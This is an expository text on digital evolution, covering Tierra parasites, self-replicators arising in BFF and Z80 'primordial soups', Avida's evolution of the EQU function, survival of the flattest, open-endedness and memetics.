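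The offspring has no copy procedure, so it cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls for one, the system searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and may find a neighbour's. The short organism then executes that code and copies itself. Ray called it a parasite. The parasite does not harm its host directly, but it competes with the host for memory and reproduces faster when both get equal time slices. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

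The error-threshold calculation in the previous section assumed that a copying error changes one instruction and leaves the program's length unchanged. In Tierra, this one-instruction mutation nearly halved the offspring's length, because the organism calculates its own length. To find the mutation's entry in the variation kernel, we would have to trace what the mutant does when it runs.

The parasite's fitness also depends on where its hosts are. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copy procedure to call it, and the resulting errors move them towards the top of the reaper's queue. As the parasites die, the hosts recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

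Ray then found a series of organisms that exploited or resisted one another.

| Organism | Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copy procedure |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs the copy procedure of a neighbour |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own; the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out in its company |
| Evading parasite | 51 | Persists alongside the resistant host |
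| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own, and makes parasites copy it too |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Succeeds only next to a similar organism |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between two social organisms and captures their processors |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the ancestor's copy procedure, control returns to the parasite at the end. The hyper-parasite's procedure instead leads into code that measures the hyper-parasite and stores its location and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which the social organisms evolved. The social organisms are 24 percent shorter than the ancestor, partly because they use three-instruction markers, and they rely on similar neighbours to pass execution back to them.

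Ray worked out how some of these organisms function by reading their code, and tested others by growing them together. In one test, he put a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts, each 79 instructions long, and the parasite multiplied a little and then vanished. When he replaced the resistant hosts with ancestors, the ancestors and parasites both persisted indefinitely. He also tested 14 other parasites of length 51, and none could invade the resistant hosts, so length alone did not explain the resistance.

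Parasites also affected how many types could coexist. In one experiment with mutation switched off, Ray started with hosts of 20 lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated it with the parasite present, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

### Why no one had to write a fitness function

In the genetic algorithms that engineers use for bus schedules, a programmer writes a formula, called the fitness function, that scores each candidate, and the software copies the high scorers. Tierra has no fitness function because the organisms copy themselves. A variant leaves more copies if it needs fewer instructions to make each one or survives longer in the reaper's queue.

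At first, only efficiency mattered. The smallest organism to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger. Once parasites appeared, resistance to them mattered too. Ray told the magazine that he had had no idea such types would appear.

Although Ray never wrote down a formula for fitness, his settings strongly affected selection. When the slicer favoured small organisms, small parasites proliferated. When it favoured large ones, lengths usually rose gradually to a plateau in the upper hundreds, though in one run they passed 23,000.

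In long runs that gave neither short nor long organisms an advantage, organisms of around 80 instructions dominated at first, and organisms of about 400 to 800 instructions later replaced them. The replacement happened within one or two million instructions, but the wait before it ranged from 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, depending on the run.

Two of these communities died out shortly after their dominant program length rose from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the organisms grew. At his copying error rates, a program of 1,000 instructions copies itself without a copying error only 37 to 67 percent of the time, so the communities seem to have crossed the error threshold. In one of them, the last organisms had sterile offspring, so the population disappeared along with its information, whereas in Eigen's model only the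 information is lost.

### Does someone have to write the first replicator?

Ray started with an organism that could already copy itself, so he left open how copying begins. Others had looked for replicators in random code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist John Koza found some by random search among programs written in Lisp. In Coreworld, a 1990 system in which programs share one memory, replicators only two instructions long often took over.

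Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each and treated every string as a program in BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 byte values are BFF instructions. These move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop. The other values do nothing, although a zero can end a loop.

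In each round, or epoch, the system picks random pairs of strings, joins each pair end to end, and runs the resulting 128 bytes as one program. It then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the soup. Because a BFF program reads from and writes to its own string, running the joined string usually changes it. If the first half contains a loop that copies it over the second half, the soup gains a copy of the first string and loses the second. One replicator that evolved copied itself backwards, with one pointer moving left while the other moved right. Because it was a palindrome, the reversed copy worked just as well.

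No rule in the system rewards copying, but a string that copies itself over others becomes more common. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the whole soup, since near-identical strings compress far more than random bytes. They made 1,000 runs under each of four conditions.

| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a mutation rate of 0.024 percent | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
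| Random, with the same mutation rate | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% |

The short runs test whether the replicators were there from the start. If they had been, they would often have taken over within 128 epochs, as the hand-written one did in 22 percent of runs. Replicators took over in only three of the 1,000 unseeded soups in that time. The last condition shows that takeovers do not need mutation, since interaction changes the strings even without it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

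The third condition also illustrates how precarious a single replicator is. Half the time it is the second string in its pair, and the code in the first may destroy it. Like the lone founder in the birth-death process, it can disappear before making any copies.

### What the interactions contribute

Two of the same researchers have since revised part of that conclusion. The compression test detects a replicator only once it has taken over, so it misses any that die out first. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test for individual programs. It runs a program against random strings, runs the resulting copies in turn for five generations, and repeats this on separate branches. It then counts how many of the program's 64 bytes keep reappearing in the right places. They classed a program as a replicator if at least 48 did.

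They could use this test to compare interaction with random sampling. The numbers below are averages for a slightly different version of BFF with a single copy instruction.

| Source of new programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Pairs of programs interacting | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
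| Random bytes, half instructions and half inert | 450,000 |
| As above, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction produced self-copying programs about six times as fast as sampling completely random bytes. But once the researchers adjusted the mix of bytes, random sampling was faster than interaction. The value 64 helps place the two pointers at the same position in each half because the strings are 64 bytes long.

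Sampling a whole new program changes all 64 bytes, while an interaction changes only one or two percent of them, so Knierim and colleagues also tried a slower process in which each byte had a 1 in 200 chance of changing. With their best mix of byte values, they found a replicator after 1.9 million programs on average, fewer than the 5 million that interaction needed. With all byte values equally likely, it took 950 million.

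So the search depends heavily on the mix of bytes. Interaction improves the mix on its own, which counts in favour of the 2024 account, but a person who knows the language can choose a better mix with a simple rule. A takeover still requires interaction, because programs that mutate separately never overwrite one another. When the researchers cancelled interactions that joined previously copied fragments into longer ones, replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they did not take over. A theory would therefore need one calculation for how long the first replicator takes to appear and another for whether it spreads.

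### Copying and solving polynomials

Programs in the BFF soup only need to copy themselves. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) gave programs a second task. It used the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 separate grids or "niches". Each niche had its own polynomial, such as x² + 3x, and in every epoch the system tested whether programs calculated it correctly for three inputs.

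A program that failed had a 0.3 chance of being allowed to start an interaction. For one that passed, the chance was

1 − 0.3*k*/512

where *k* is the average number of steps it used, up to 512. A solver that took 100 steps therefore had a 0.94 chance. Passing the test did not copy the program. It still had to contain code that overwrote its partner, and a perfect solver without such code would sooner or later be overwritten itself. Most partners were neighbours in the same niche, but 5 percent came from anywhere in the population.

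Over a million epochs, copying and problem-solving evolved together in the same programs. The earliest common replicators used pairs of instructions called Load and Push. Each pair copied two bytes, so a replicator needed a long chain of them, which filled all 32 bytes of the program. As these replicators spread, the number of solved tasks fell. They were later replaced by replicators that used LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, so the rest of the program could hold code for the task, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

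The researchers then tested whether the tasks had caused this change. Without tasks, LDIR replicators still took over, but more slowly. They probably took over because they survive mutation better. When the researchers removed LDIR and its close relatives from the language, a loop that copied one byte at a time evolved instead. It reliably replaced Load–Push only when there were tasks to solve. Without tasks, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

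Because extra steps were penalized, many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs stopped early during the test but not during interactions. The system put the test input in a processor register that it set to zero before each interaction, so the register was nonzero only during the test, for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. These programs stopped early when the register was nonzero, which saved steps in the test and kept their copying code active during interactions.

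The population solved more of the harder tasks when the system copied programs automatically than when the copying mechanism had to evolve along with the solutions, because the whole program was free for calculation and every copy was exact. Occasional contact between niches did help, as solutions to easier polynomials spread to niches with harder ones. The fitness of a new program therefore depended on which problems its neighbours had already solved. When the researchers instead gave a single task to the entire population, 32 times the size of one niche, it solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks.

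### When copying costs energy

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) added a limited energy supply to a similar Z80 soup of 16,384 random programs. Each program receives 24 units of energy per epoch and spends one on every instruction. Both programs in a pair run at the same time, and the one with more energy runs faster. If they have E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> units, the first executes the next instruction with probability E<sub>1</sub>/(E<sub>1</sub> + E<sub>2</sub>).

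A new instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner, but a fifth of it is lost in the transfer. The researchers could write an efficient replicator in 11 bytes, which uses 11 units of energy to run under their payoff formula. If a theft takes 16 units, each program's energy changes as follows.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

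A program gains more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If energy gained translated directly into copies, replicator dynamics would predict that programs that steal take over a randomly mixed population.

In the simulations, replicators evolved and stealing stayed rare, even though programs met at random and had no memory of earlier encounters. The researchers call the programs that do not steal cooperative, but only because they leave their partner's energy alone. These programs still reproduce by overwriting their partner.

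To explain the result, Jha and colleagues built a simpler model of fixed cooperators and defectors. Defectors took over when energy after the encounter determined who replicated, as the standard theory predicts, but cooperators took over when energy before the encounter did. The payoffs were identical, so the order of events alone reversed the outcome. In a further version, offspring inherited both the order of events and the strategy, and cooperators won as long as mutual defection did not increase the total energy.

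The simpler model shows how cooperation can win, but it is harder to tell how much of the Z80 result it explains. The researchers also derived an upper bound on the survival of thieves. This bound falls steeply when thieves steal so much that the pair runs out of energy before it can copy anything, but the thieves in the simulations stayed well below it. In separate runs with a version of STEAL that was easier to evolve, thieves averaged 31 percent of the population when they took 16 units at a time, 8 percent at 24, and 30 percent at 64. A starvation limit alone would not produce this pattern. Their share also showed no clear trend with the efficiency of stealing.

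When some places received much more energy than others, complex replicators persisted only in populations whose members interacted with their neighbours. Randomly mixed populations declined into simple programs with little energy.

### Can anyone predict which replicators will appear?

In all these systems, the processor supplies the map from inherited text to behaviour that the general equations lack. Anyone can run a program and count its copies. In principle, they can also find the variation kernel by mutating the program, running it and recording what it produces. But they would have to do this for each program, and often for each set of neighbours, and there are 32<sup>80</sup> (about 10<sup>120</sup>) possible Tierra programs of the ancestor's length.

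A rough equation describes the search for the first replicator. If a fraction F of random programs can copy themselves, a random search will need about 1/F attempts to find one. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) expresses this rarity as information content, roughly the number of instructions that have to be exactly right. It reports a search of a billion random 15-instruction programs in Avida, a successor to Tierra whose instruction set has 26 instructions. The search found 58 replicators, so the information content is −log<sub>26</sub>(58/10<sup>9</sup>), or about 5.1 instructions out of 15.

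The length of a known replicator is a much worse guide. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) gives the calculation for a typical hand-written replicator of 15 instructions. If it were the only one of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. Judging by the 58 replicators actually found, that estimate is too pessimistic by a factor of about a hundred trillion. The shortest possible Avida replicator has eight instructions. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) describes a search of all nine-instruction programs that found 36,171 replicators, most of them in a few large clusters of near-identical sequences.

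These figures apply only to the instruction set that produced them, as *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) points out, so each new language needs its own count. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also had to test languages individually. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, their shortest replicator was 60 bytes long, and in a variant of SUBLEQ it was 25 bytes. No replicator arose in either of these two languages after billions of executions, although a hand-written one often took over quickly. They suspect that length matters but is not the only factor, and acknowledge that they have no general theory of which languages give rise to replicators.

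The Avida searches counted only programs that could found a growing colony by themselves. Even a complete search of this kind would have missed Ray's 45-instruction parasite, which cannot copy itself without a host.

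## Do Avida's organisms obey the equations?

Ray's 45-instruction parasite could not reproduce in Avida, where by default no organism can run another's code. Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown, inspired by Tierra, designed the first version of Avida at Caltech in 1993. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami credits Tierra with showing that computer programs can evolve. He wanted to do controlled experiments on such programs, as the biologist Richard Lenski does with *E. coli* bacteria. *Avida* (Ofria, Bryson and Wilke, 2009) describes the software as a platform that gives researchers detailed control over the conditions and a large set of measuring tools. Those tools let us compare what the programs do with what the equations predict.

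### How Avida differs from Tierra

Each Avida organism is a circular string of instructions from a set of 26, with its own simulated processor and its own region of memory. In Tierra, a program's fitness could depend on its neighbours, because a parasite needed a host nearby. In Avida, a researcher can run one organism alone, measure how fast it copies itself, and expect the same rate when it runs among others, provided the organisms do not use up one another's rewards. The quasispecies model assumes that fitness is constant in this way.

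Avida's organisms also have positions. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used a grid of 3,600 cells, each holding at most one organism. Each newborn goes at random into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, and any organism already there dies. Tierra's reaper tended to kill faulty programs first, but on this grid nothing in an organism's code protects it from a neighbour's offspring. Selection therefore acts through the copying rate, and we can't use the experiment to find out whether programs would evolve to resist removal.

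The grid also slows the spread of a successful type, because many of its offspring replace their own relatives. The replicator-mutator equation doesn't include the organisms' positions, so it will tend to overestimate how fast a type takes over a grid, even when it correctly predicts which type will win.

The third difference is that Avida's organisms can earn extra processor time by performing logic tasks on numbers that the system supplies.

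### Merit divided by copying time

An organism's share of processor time is proportional to its merit, which is its length multiplied by all the rewards it has earned. Its fitness is its merit divided by the number of instructions it executes to copy itself. Avida-ED, a teaching version of the software, labels merit the energy acquisition rate and the number of instructions the offspring cost. Their ratio is the rate at which the organism produces offspring.

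Lenski and colleagues used an ancestor that was 50 instructions long and had to execute 189 instructions to copy itself. The other three organisms in this table are invented.

| Organism | Length | Product of rewards | Merit | Instructions executed per copy | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 50 | 1 | 50 | 189 | 0.26 |
| Twice as long, no tasks | 100 | 1 | 100 | 378 | 0.26 |
| Performs one task worth 2 | 50 | 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
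| Performs tasks worth 2 and 4 | 50 | 8 | 400 | 210 | 1.90 |

Multiplying by length removes the advantage of being short. Ray could do the same with Tierra's slicer. The third organism copies itself less efficiently than the ancestor because it spends 11 more instructions on the task, but it gets twice the processor time and so leaves 1.9 times as many offspring. Only these ratios matter, because the total number of organisms is fixed.

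Avida therefore has something close to a written fitness function, which Tierra lacked. The experimenters set the reward for each task, but a mutation's effect on fitness depends on what the mutated program does when it runs.

### How the EQU function evolved

Lenski and colleagues wanted to know how a complicated ability could evolve by small steps. They rewarded nine logic functions, each of which turns one or two 32-bit strings into another. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, EQU turns the four-bit strings 1100 and 1010 into 1001.

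Only one of the 26 instructions, NAND, performs a logic operation. It outputs a 0 where both strings have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build every other function by combining NAND operations with instructions that fetch, move and output the strings. The reward for a function doubled with each NAND operation it needs.

| NAND operations needed | Functions | Reward (multiplies merit by) |
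|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR_N | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND_N | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

An organism could earn each reward only once in its life, and an output with a single wrong bit earned nothing. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it couldn't also copy itself.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of the ancestor, which could reproduce but performed none of the functions. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25 percent chance of being miscopied, and each new genome also had a 5 percent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 percent chance of losing one. A copy of the ancestor therefore had an average of 0.225 mutations. The runs lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

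| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

In the last condition, the populations had more chances to find EQU by luck than the fully rewarded populations did. Their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations faster, so they produced an average of about 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million. But without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could be built.

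The middle row covers 36 different environments with ten populations each, and EQU evolved at least once in every environment. No single simpler function or pair of them was necessary. The immediate parents of the first EQU organisms performed between four and all eight of the simpler functions (median seven), and each function was missing from at least one parent.

Lenski and colleagues chose a function that organisms could build out of other rewarded functions. Critics might say this rigged the experiment, but the researchers reply that evolutionary theory requires it and that their control confirms this. That is a fair defence of Darwin. To forecast the outcome, though, one would need to know which functions were rewarded, and no general equation contains that list. The same ancestor with the same mutation rates evolved EQU in almost half the runs under one list of rewards and in none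 under the other.

### A harmful step on the way

Avida can record every birth, so Lenski and colleagues could trace the line of descent in one successful population from its ancestor to its final dominant type. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 left it unchanged.

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these, step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two individuals ever had this genotype. The next mutation produced EQU but destroyed another simple function, AND. Counting only the rewards for functions, merit first fell by half and then rose eightfold, because EQU multiplied it by 32 and the loss of AND divided it by 4.

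The harmful mutation might have been present only by chance when EQU appeared. To test this, the researchers reversed that mutation, from step 110, in the first EQU organism, and EQU disappeared. They repeated the test in the other successful populations. In five of the 23, the mutation just before EQU had been harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

They also took the first organism that could perform EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. Replacing any one of 35 instructions stopped it from performing EQU. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. One mutation had therefore completed a mechanism whose other parts were already in place, most of them already used for simpler functions.

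The equations would probably not have predicted step 111. The variation kernel is easy to write down for Avida's sequences. A point mutation replaces an instruction with one of the 25 others at random, so a particular substitution at a particular place has a probability of 0.0025/25, or one in 10,000, per copy. If EQU needed exactly one such substitution, two individuals with a handful of offspring had very little chance of producing it. A biologist who knew the fitness of every genotype then alive would have expected the pair to die out.

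But we can learn little about the chance of evolving EQU from the chance of this one route. The 23 successful populations reached it in 51 to 721 steps, through point mutations, insertions, deletions and a duplication, and with different simpler functions in place. Lenski and colleagues infer that very many possible routes must exist, each extremely unlikely. To add up their probabilities, we would have to know which of the untried genotypes along them work.

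### Survival of the flattest

The equations work much better when the types already exist and someone has measured them. For example, the quasispecies model predicts that when the mutation rate is high, slow copiers on a low, broad fitness peak can displace fast copiers on a high, narrow one. Researchers call this survival of the flattest. It happens because most mutants of a program on the narrow peak are much less fit than their parents, while most mutants on the broad peak are nearly as fit as theirs.

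Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain why robustness to mutations matters more at higher mutation rates. They compare two strains that copy themselves at the same speed and whose mutations are either harmless or fatal. One in ten mutations is harmless in strain A, and one in five in strain B. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55 percent of A's offspring and 60 percent of B's are viable, so B grows about 9 percent faster. If every offspring carries a mutation, 10 percent of A's and 20 percent of B's are viable, so B grows twice as fast.

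If A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B, A wins at low mutation rates. But once more than about 91 percent of offspring carry a mutation, B wins because its larger share of viable offspring outweighs A's speed. In general, a strain grows in proportion to σQ, where σ is its copying speed and Q is the fraction of its offspring that are viable, so predicting the winner from σ alone may give the wrong answer.

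Harris gives a formula for a smoother landscape. He describes each genotype by *d* continuous numbers and gives the fitness peak the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian) with height f<sub>max</sub> and width *s*. Mutations move offspring away from their parents by random amounts that also follow a bell curve, with width σ. (This σ is a distance, unlike the copying speed above.) The population settles into a cloud around the peak, and the cloud grows by the following factor per generation:

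λ = f<sub>max</sub> × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]<sup>d/2</sup>

Here ν = σ²/s² is the variance of the mutations divided by the variance of the peak. When mutations are small compared with the width of the peak, ν is close to zero and the bracket is close to one, so the cloud grows almost as fast as its best member.

For example, take two widely separated peaks in two dimensions. One has height 2 and is as wide as the mutations, so ν = 1. The other has height 1 and is ten times as wide, so ν = 0.01. The bracket is 2/(3 + √5) ≈ 0.38 for the narrow peak and 0.90 for the broad one, which gives growth factors of 0.76 and 0.90. The cloud on the lower peak therefore grows by about 18 percent relative to the other in each generation, and the ratio between them changes thirtyfold in twenty generations. Growth factors below 1 need not mean extinction, because in this model outside conditions set the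 total population and the equation describes only shares.

With smaller mutations the result reverses.

| Variance of mutations | Growth on the narrow peak (height 2) | Growth on the broad peak (height 1) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.76 | 0.90 | Broad |
| 63% of that | 0.92 | 0.92 | Neither |
| 1% of that | 1.81 | 0.99 | Narrow |

Adding dimensions penalizes narrow peaks much more, because a mutant can fall off in more directions. With the original mutations and ten dimensions instead of two, the growth factors are about 0.016 and 0.61.

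### Testing the prediction in Avida

In 2001 Wilke, Adami and three colleagues tested the prediction with digital organisms. Each of 40 ancestors founded two populations, which evolved under identical conditions except that one had a rate of 0.5 mutations per genome per replication and the other had a rate of 2. After 1,000 generations, the organisms from the low-rate populations (A) tended to copy themselves faster than their counterparts from the high-rate populations (B).

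The researchers then chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. Without mutations, A copied itself at least 50 percent faster than B in all 12 pairs, and more than ten times as fast in two of them. The researchers had the members of each pair compete directly at a range of mutation rates. Wilke and Adami report that A won every time at low mutation rates, but that B drove A to extinction in all 12 pairs at high rates.

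The organisms on the flatter peaks had evolved there because their mutation rate was high. Wilke told Caltech that organisms can trade copying speed for robustness against mutations, or robustness for speed. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) reports that the robust programs had evolved looser connections between vital sections of their code, so that the effects of separate mutations were on average independent. This recoding often slowed them somewhat.

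The test also meets the conditions for a calibrated model, because the prediction comes from separate measurements. With the strains kept apart, the researchers could measure how the average fitness of each falls as the mutation rate rises, then predict that B would start to win where the two curves cross. In Wilke and Adami's plotted example, this happens at about 1.25 mutations per genome.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, obtained the same 12 pairs and repeated the competitions. Avida needs a provisional fitness value for each organism it has not yet measured, so that thousands of newcomers do not all reproduce at once. Comas and colleagues noticed that the original experiment had assigned these values at random but reused the same set in every competition between the members of a pair.

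Comas and colleagues got similar crossover points when they reused the original values, but most of the crossovers moved when they drew new values for each competition. In populations of 3,600, the average crossover rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome. The crossover rose in eight pairs, stayed about the same in two, and fell from 3.5 to 0.5 in one. The twelfth pair showed no clear pattern.

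The simple theory doesn't explain this. If each strain grows at its own constant rate, a head start changes how long the winner takes but not which strain wins. Chance can decide a close contest in a small population, but most of the crossovers were still above the original values with 10,000 organisms. The theory's main claim, that slower strains can win at high mutation rates, therefore held in the second test, but the exact mutation rate at which they begin to win looks less certain than the first test suggested.

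Comas and colleagues also doubted that the effect mattered for RNA viruses. These viruses have measured mutation rates of around one per genome or lower, and most of the corrected crossovers were at higher rates. Wilke and Adami had already conceded in 2003 that virologists had no clear case of a slower strain displacing a faster one in this way. Harris later cited a 2007 experiment by Sanjuán and colleagues as confirming the prediction in viruses.

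### Types that do not exist yet

Both competitions began with two strains, each in large numbers. Wilke and Adami point out that the theory as they first present it covers only this case and does not explain how a strain reaches a flatter peak. A single mutant that lands there copies itself more slowly than the organisms around it, and it may die before its robustness helps it.

They extend the theory with the mathematics of branching processes, which include the birth-death process. A lone mutant has some chance of taking over if and only if the strain that would grow from it has an advantage over the established one. The mutant's own copying speed has only a minor effect on that chance, which depends mainly on how well its mutant descendants do. This is a gain, but someone still has to specify the mutant and its surroundings before doing the calculation.

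The other equations likewise need a list of types with known fitnesses, and they do not predict which new types will appear. For Avida programs of the ancestor's length, a complete list would have 26<sup>50</sup> entries, or about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup>. It would be longer still if genomes can lengthen, as they did in most of the successful populations. A typical population in the EQU experiment produced about 12 million genotypes.

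Repeated runs allow another kind of forecast. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, so a new population under the same conditions has a probability of about 33 to 60 percent of evolving it, allowing for chance in the original sample. This estimate uses no theory of selection and applies only to those conditions. Applying it to the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU would have led us to expect about 23 successes, but none of them evolved it.

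### Has any digital system shown open-ended evolution?

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it produces new adaptations or new kinds of organism indefinitely, but they also use the term more loosely. The software paper *avidaR* calls Avida a framework of open-ended evolution in passing, and Caltech's account of the 2001 experiment says evolution in Avida is open-ended because no one specifies its target in advance. Tierra also meets that weaker standard. The stronger standard is hard to test, because no finite run can show that novelty will never stop.

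Fitness in the EQU environment cannot exceed 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million. That is the product of the nine rewards, which is multiplied by an organism's length divided by the number of instructions it executes to copy itself. This ratio cannot exceed one, because an organism copies its genome one instruction at a time and so has to execute at least as many instructions as it copies. The population that Lenski and colleagues followed in detail was performing all nine functions by step 306, and from then on it could improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

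New genotypes can keep appearing after adaptation has stopped, so counting them is a poor measure of open-endedness. In the same population, 132 of the 233 steps after EQU had no effect on fitness. In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and their colleagues developed statistics that try to separate adaptation from this neutral drift. They credit each type with activity for as long as it persists, then compare the result with a "shadow" population that has the same births, deaths and mutations but in which chance alone determines which members reproduce. Types that persist longer than expected from the shadow population are probably useful. Evolution counts as unbounded if useful types keep arising and either their diversity or their accumulated activity keeps growing. By these measures, the fossil record looked unbounded and the artificial systems they examined did not.

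Complexity has to be measured separately, because a population could keep replacing one simple type with another. Lenski and colleagues replaced instructions one at a time to count how many a function requires. This count can be too low if the code contains redundant instructions that compensate when one is replaced. For this reason, one evolved organism appeared to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the best handwritten program.

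The primordial soups of 2026 don't show a digital system meeting the stronger standard either. In the soup that Cicala and colleagues built, the programs had only 32 bytes and a fixed list of polynomials to solve, so their growth in ability had to end. In the soup with limited energy, some populations became simpler over time.

Harris assumes endless novelty in his model, where programs form a tree that branches forever and no program appears in more than one generation. Fitness can still fall towards zero, so a process that produces new programs forever need not produce better ones.

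## Does memetics supply a formal model?

Memetics studies culture as a population of replicators, or things that get copied. The biologist Richard Dawkins started it in one chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that all life, wherever it occurs, evolves through the differential survival of replicators, and that DNA is only the replicator that happens to prevail on Earth. Human culture contains another, which he called the meme. His examples include tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of building arches, all of which pass from brain to brain by imitation in a broad sense.

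He found a simpler case in birdsong. On an island off New Zealand, P. F. Jenkins found about nine songs among the male saddlebacks. Young males learned songs from their neighbours rather than inheriting them from their fathers. New songs arose when a bird made a mistake, such as repeating a note or joining parts of two songs, and other birds sometimes copied the new version accurately. A researcher can count the songs and their singers, which is much harder to do with human beliefs.

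Dawkins listed three qualities of a successful replicator: longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity. They correspond to quantities in the equations for digital organisms. If the holders of a meme pass it on at a rate *b* and forget it at a rate *d*, and a fraction *q* of the copies are faithful, the number of holders grows at a rate of *bq* − *d*. Dawkins wrote no equations himself, but he suggested rough measures of a meme's success, such as citations of a scientific idea, the number of people whistling a tune in the street, and sales of a style of shoe.

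He also guessed that fecundity matters much more than the longevity of any one copy. The algebra partly supports him. If *b* is 1.0 per year, *d* is 0.5 and every copy is faithful, doubling *b* raises the growth rate from 0.5 to 1.5, whereas halving *d* raises it only to 0.75. But either change doubles the number of people each holder passes the meme to before forgetting it, from two to four.

Dawkins admitted that his argument was weak on copying fidelity, since scientists change an idea somewhat whenever they pass it on. He suggested that the meme of Darwin's theory is whatever all the brains that understand the theory have in common, so the differences between their versions are by definition not part of it. This makes copying errors hard to measure, because a researcher who finds a garbled version can always say that the garbled part doesn't belong to the meme. Dawkins also left the size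 of a meme open. A whole symphony might be one meme, and so might a single phrase from it that a radio station uses as a call sign.

### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore extended the argument in *Temes* (2010). Genes produced animals that could imitate, and imitation gave rise to memes. Memes led people to build computers, and she argued that a third replicator was now emerging, digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. She called it the teme, short for technological meme, and later renamed it the treme in *Tremes*. In *The Next Replicator* (2015), she applied the idea to machines that think.

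Blackmore acknowledged in 2010 that people still did most of the varying and selecting. Her main example of a machine doing both was a search engine, which selects pages by its own algorithm and presents them in a new combination. The example is weak because a page of search results usually has no descendants. A web page that other programs copy more often because it ranks highly would fit her definition better.

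Blackmore also distinguishes between copying a product and copying the instructions for making it. Someone who learns a song by ear copies the product, so a wrong note can pass to the next learner. A factory that makes discs uses the master as its instructions, so a scratch on one disc isn't passed on to others. Von Neumann's tape gave his machines the same protection. In *Gene and Meme* (2024), Blackmore suggests that culture is moving towards copying instructions, but she gives no rate for this change. Her theory of the third replicator, like Dawkins's theory of the second, is verbal.

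### Equations for who learns from whom

Geneticists and anthropologists developed the mathematics of cultural change separately from memetics. In 1976 Dawkins mentioned the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza as exploring similar ideas. In 1981 Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman published *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, which adapts the methods of population genetics to traits that people learn. They distinguished vertical transmission (from parents to children), horizontal transmission (between peers) and oblique transmission (from older people other than the parents).

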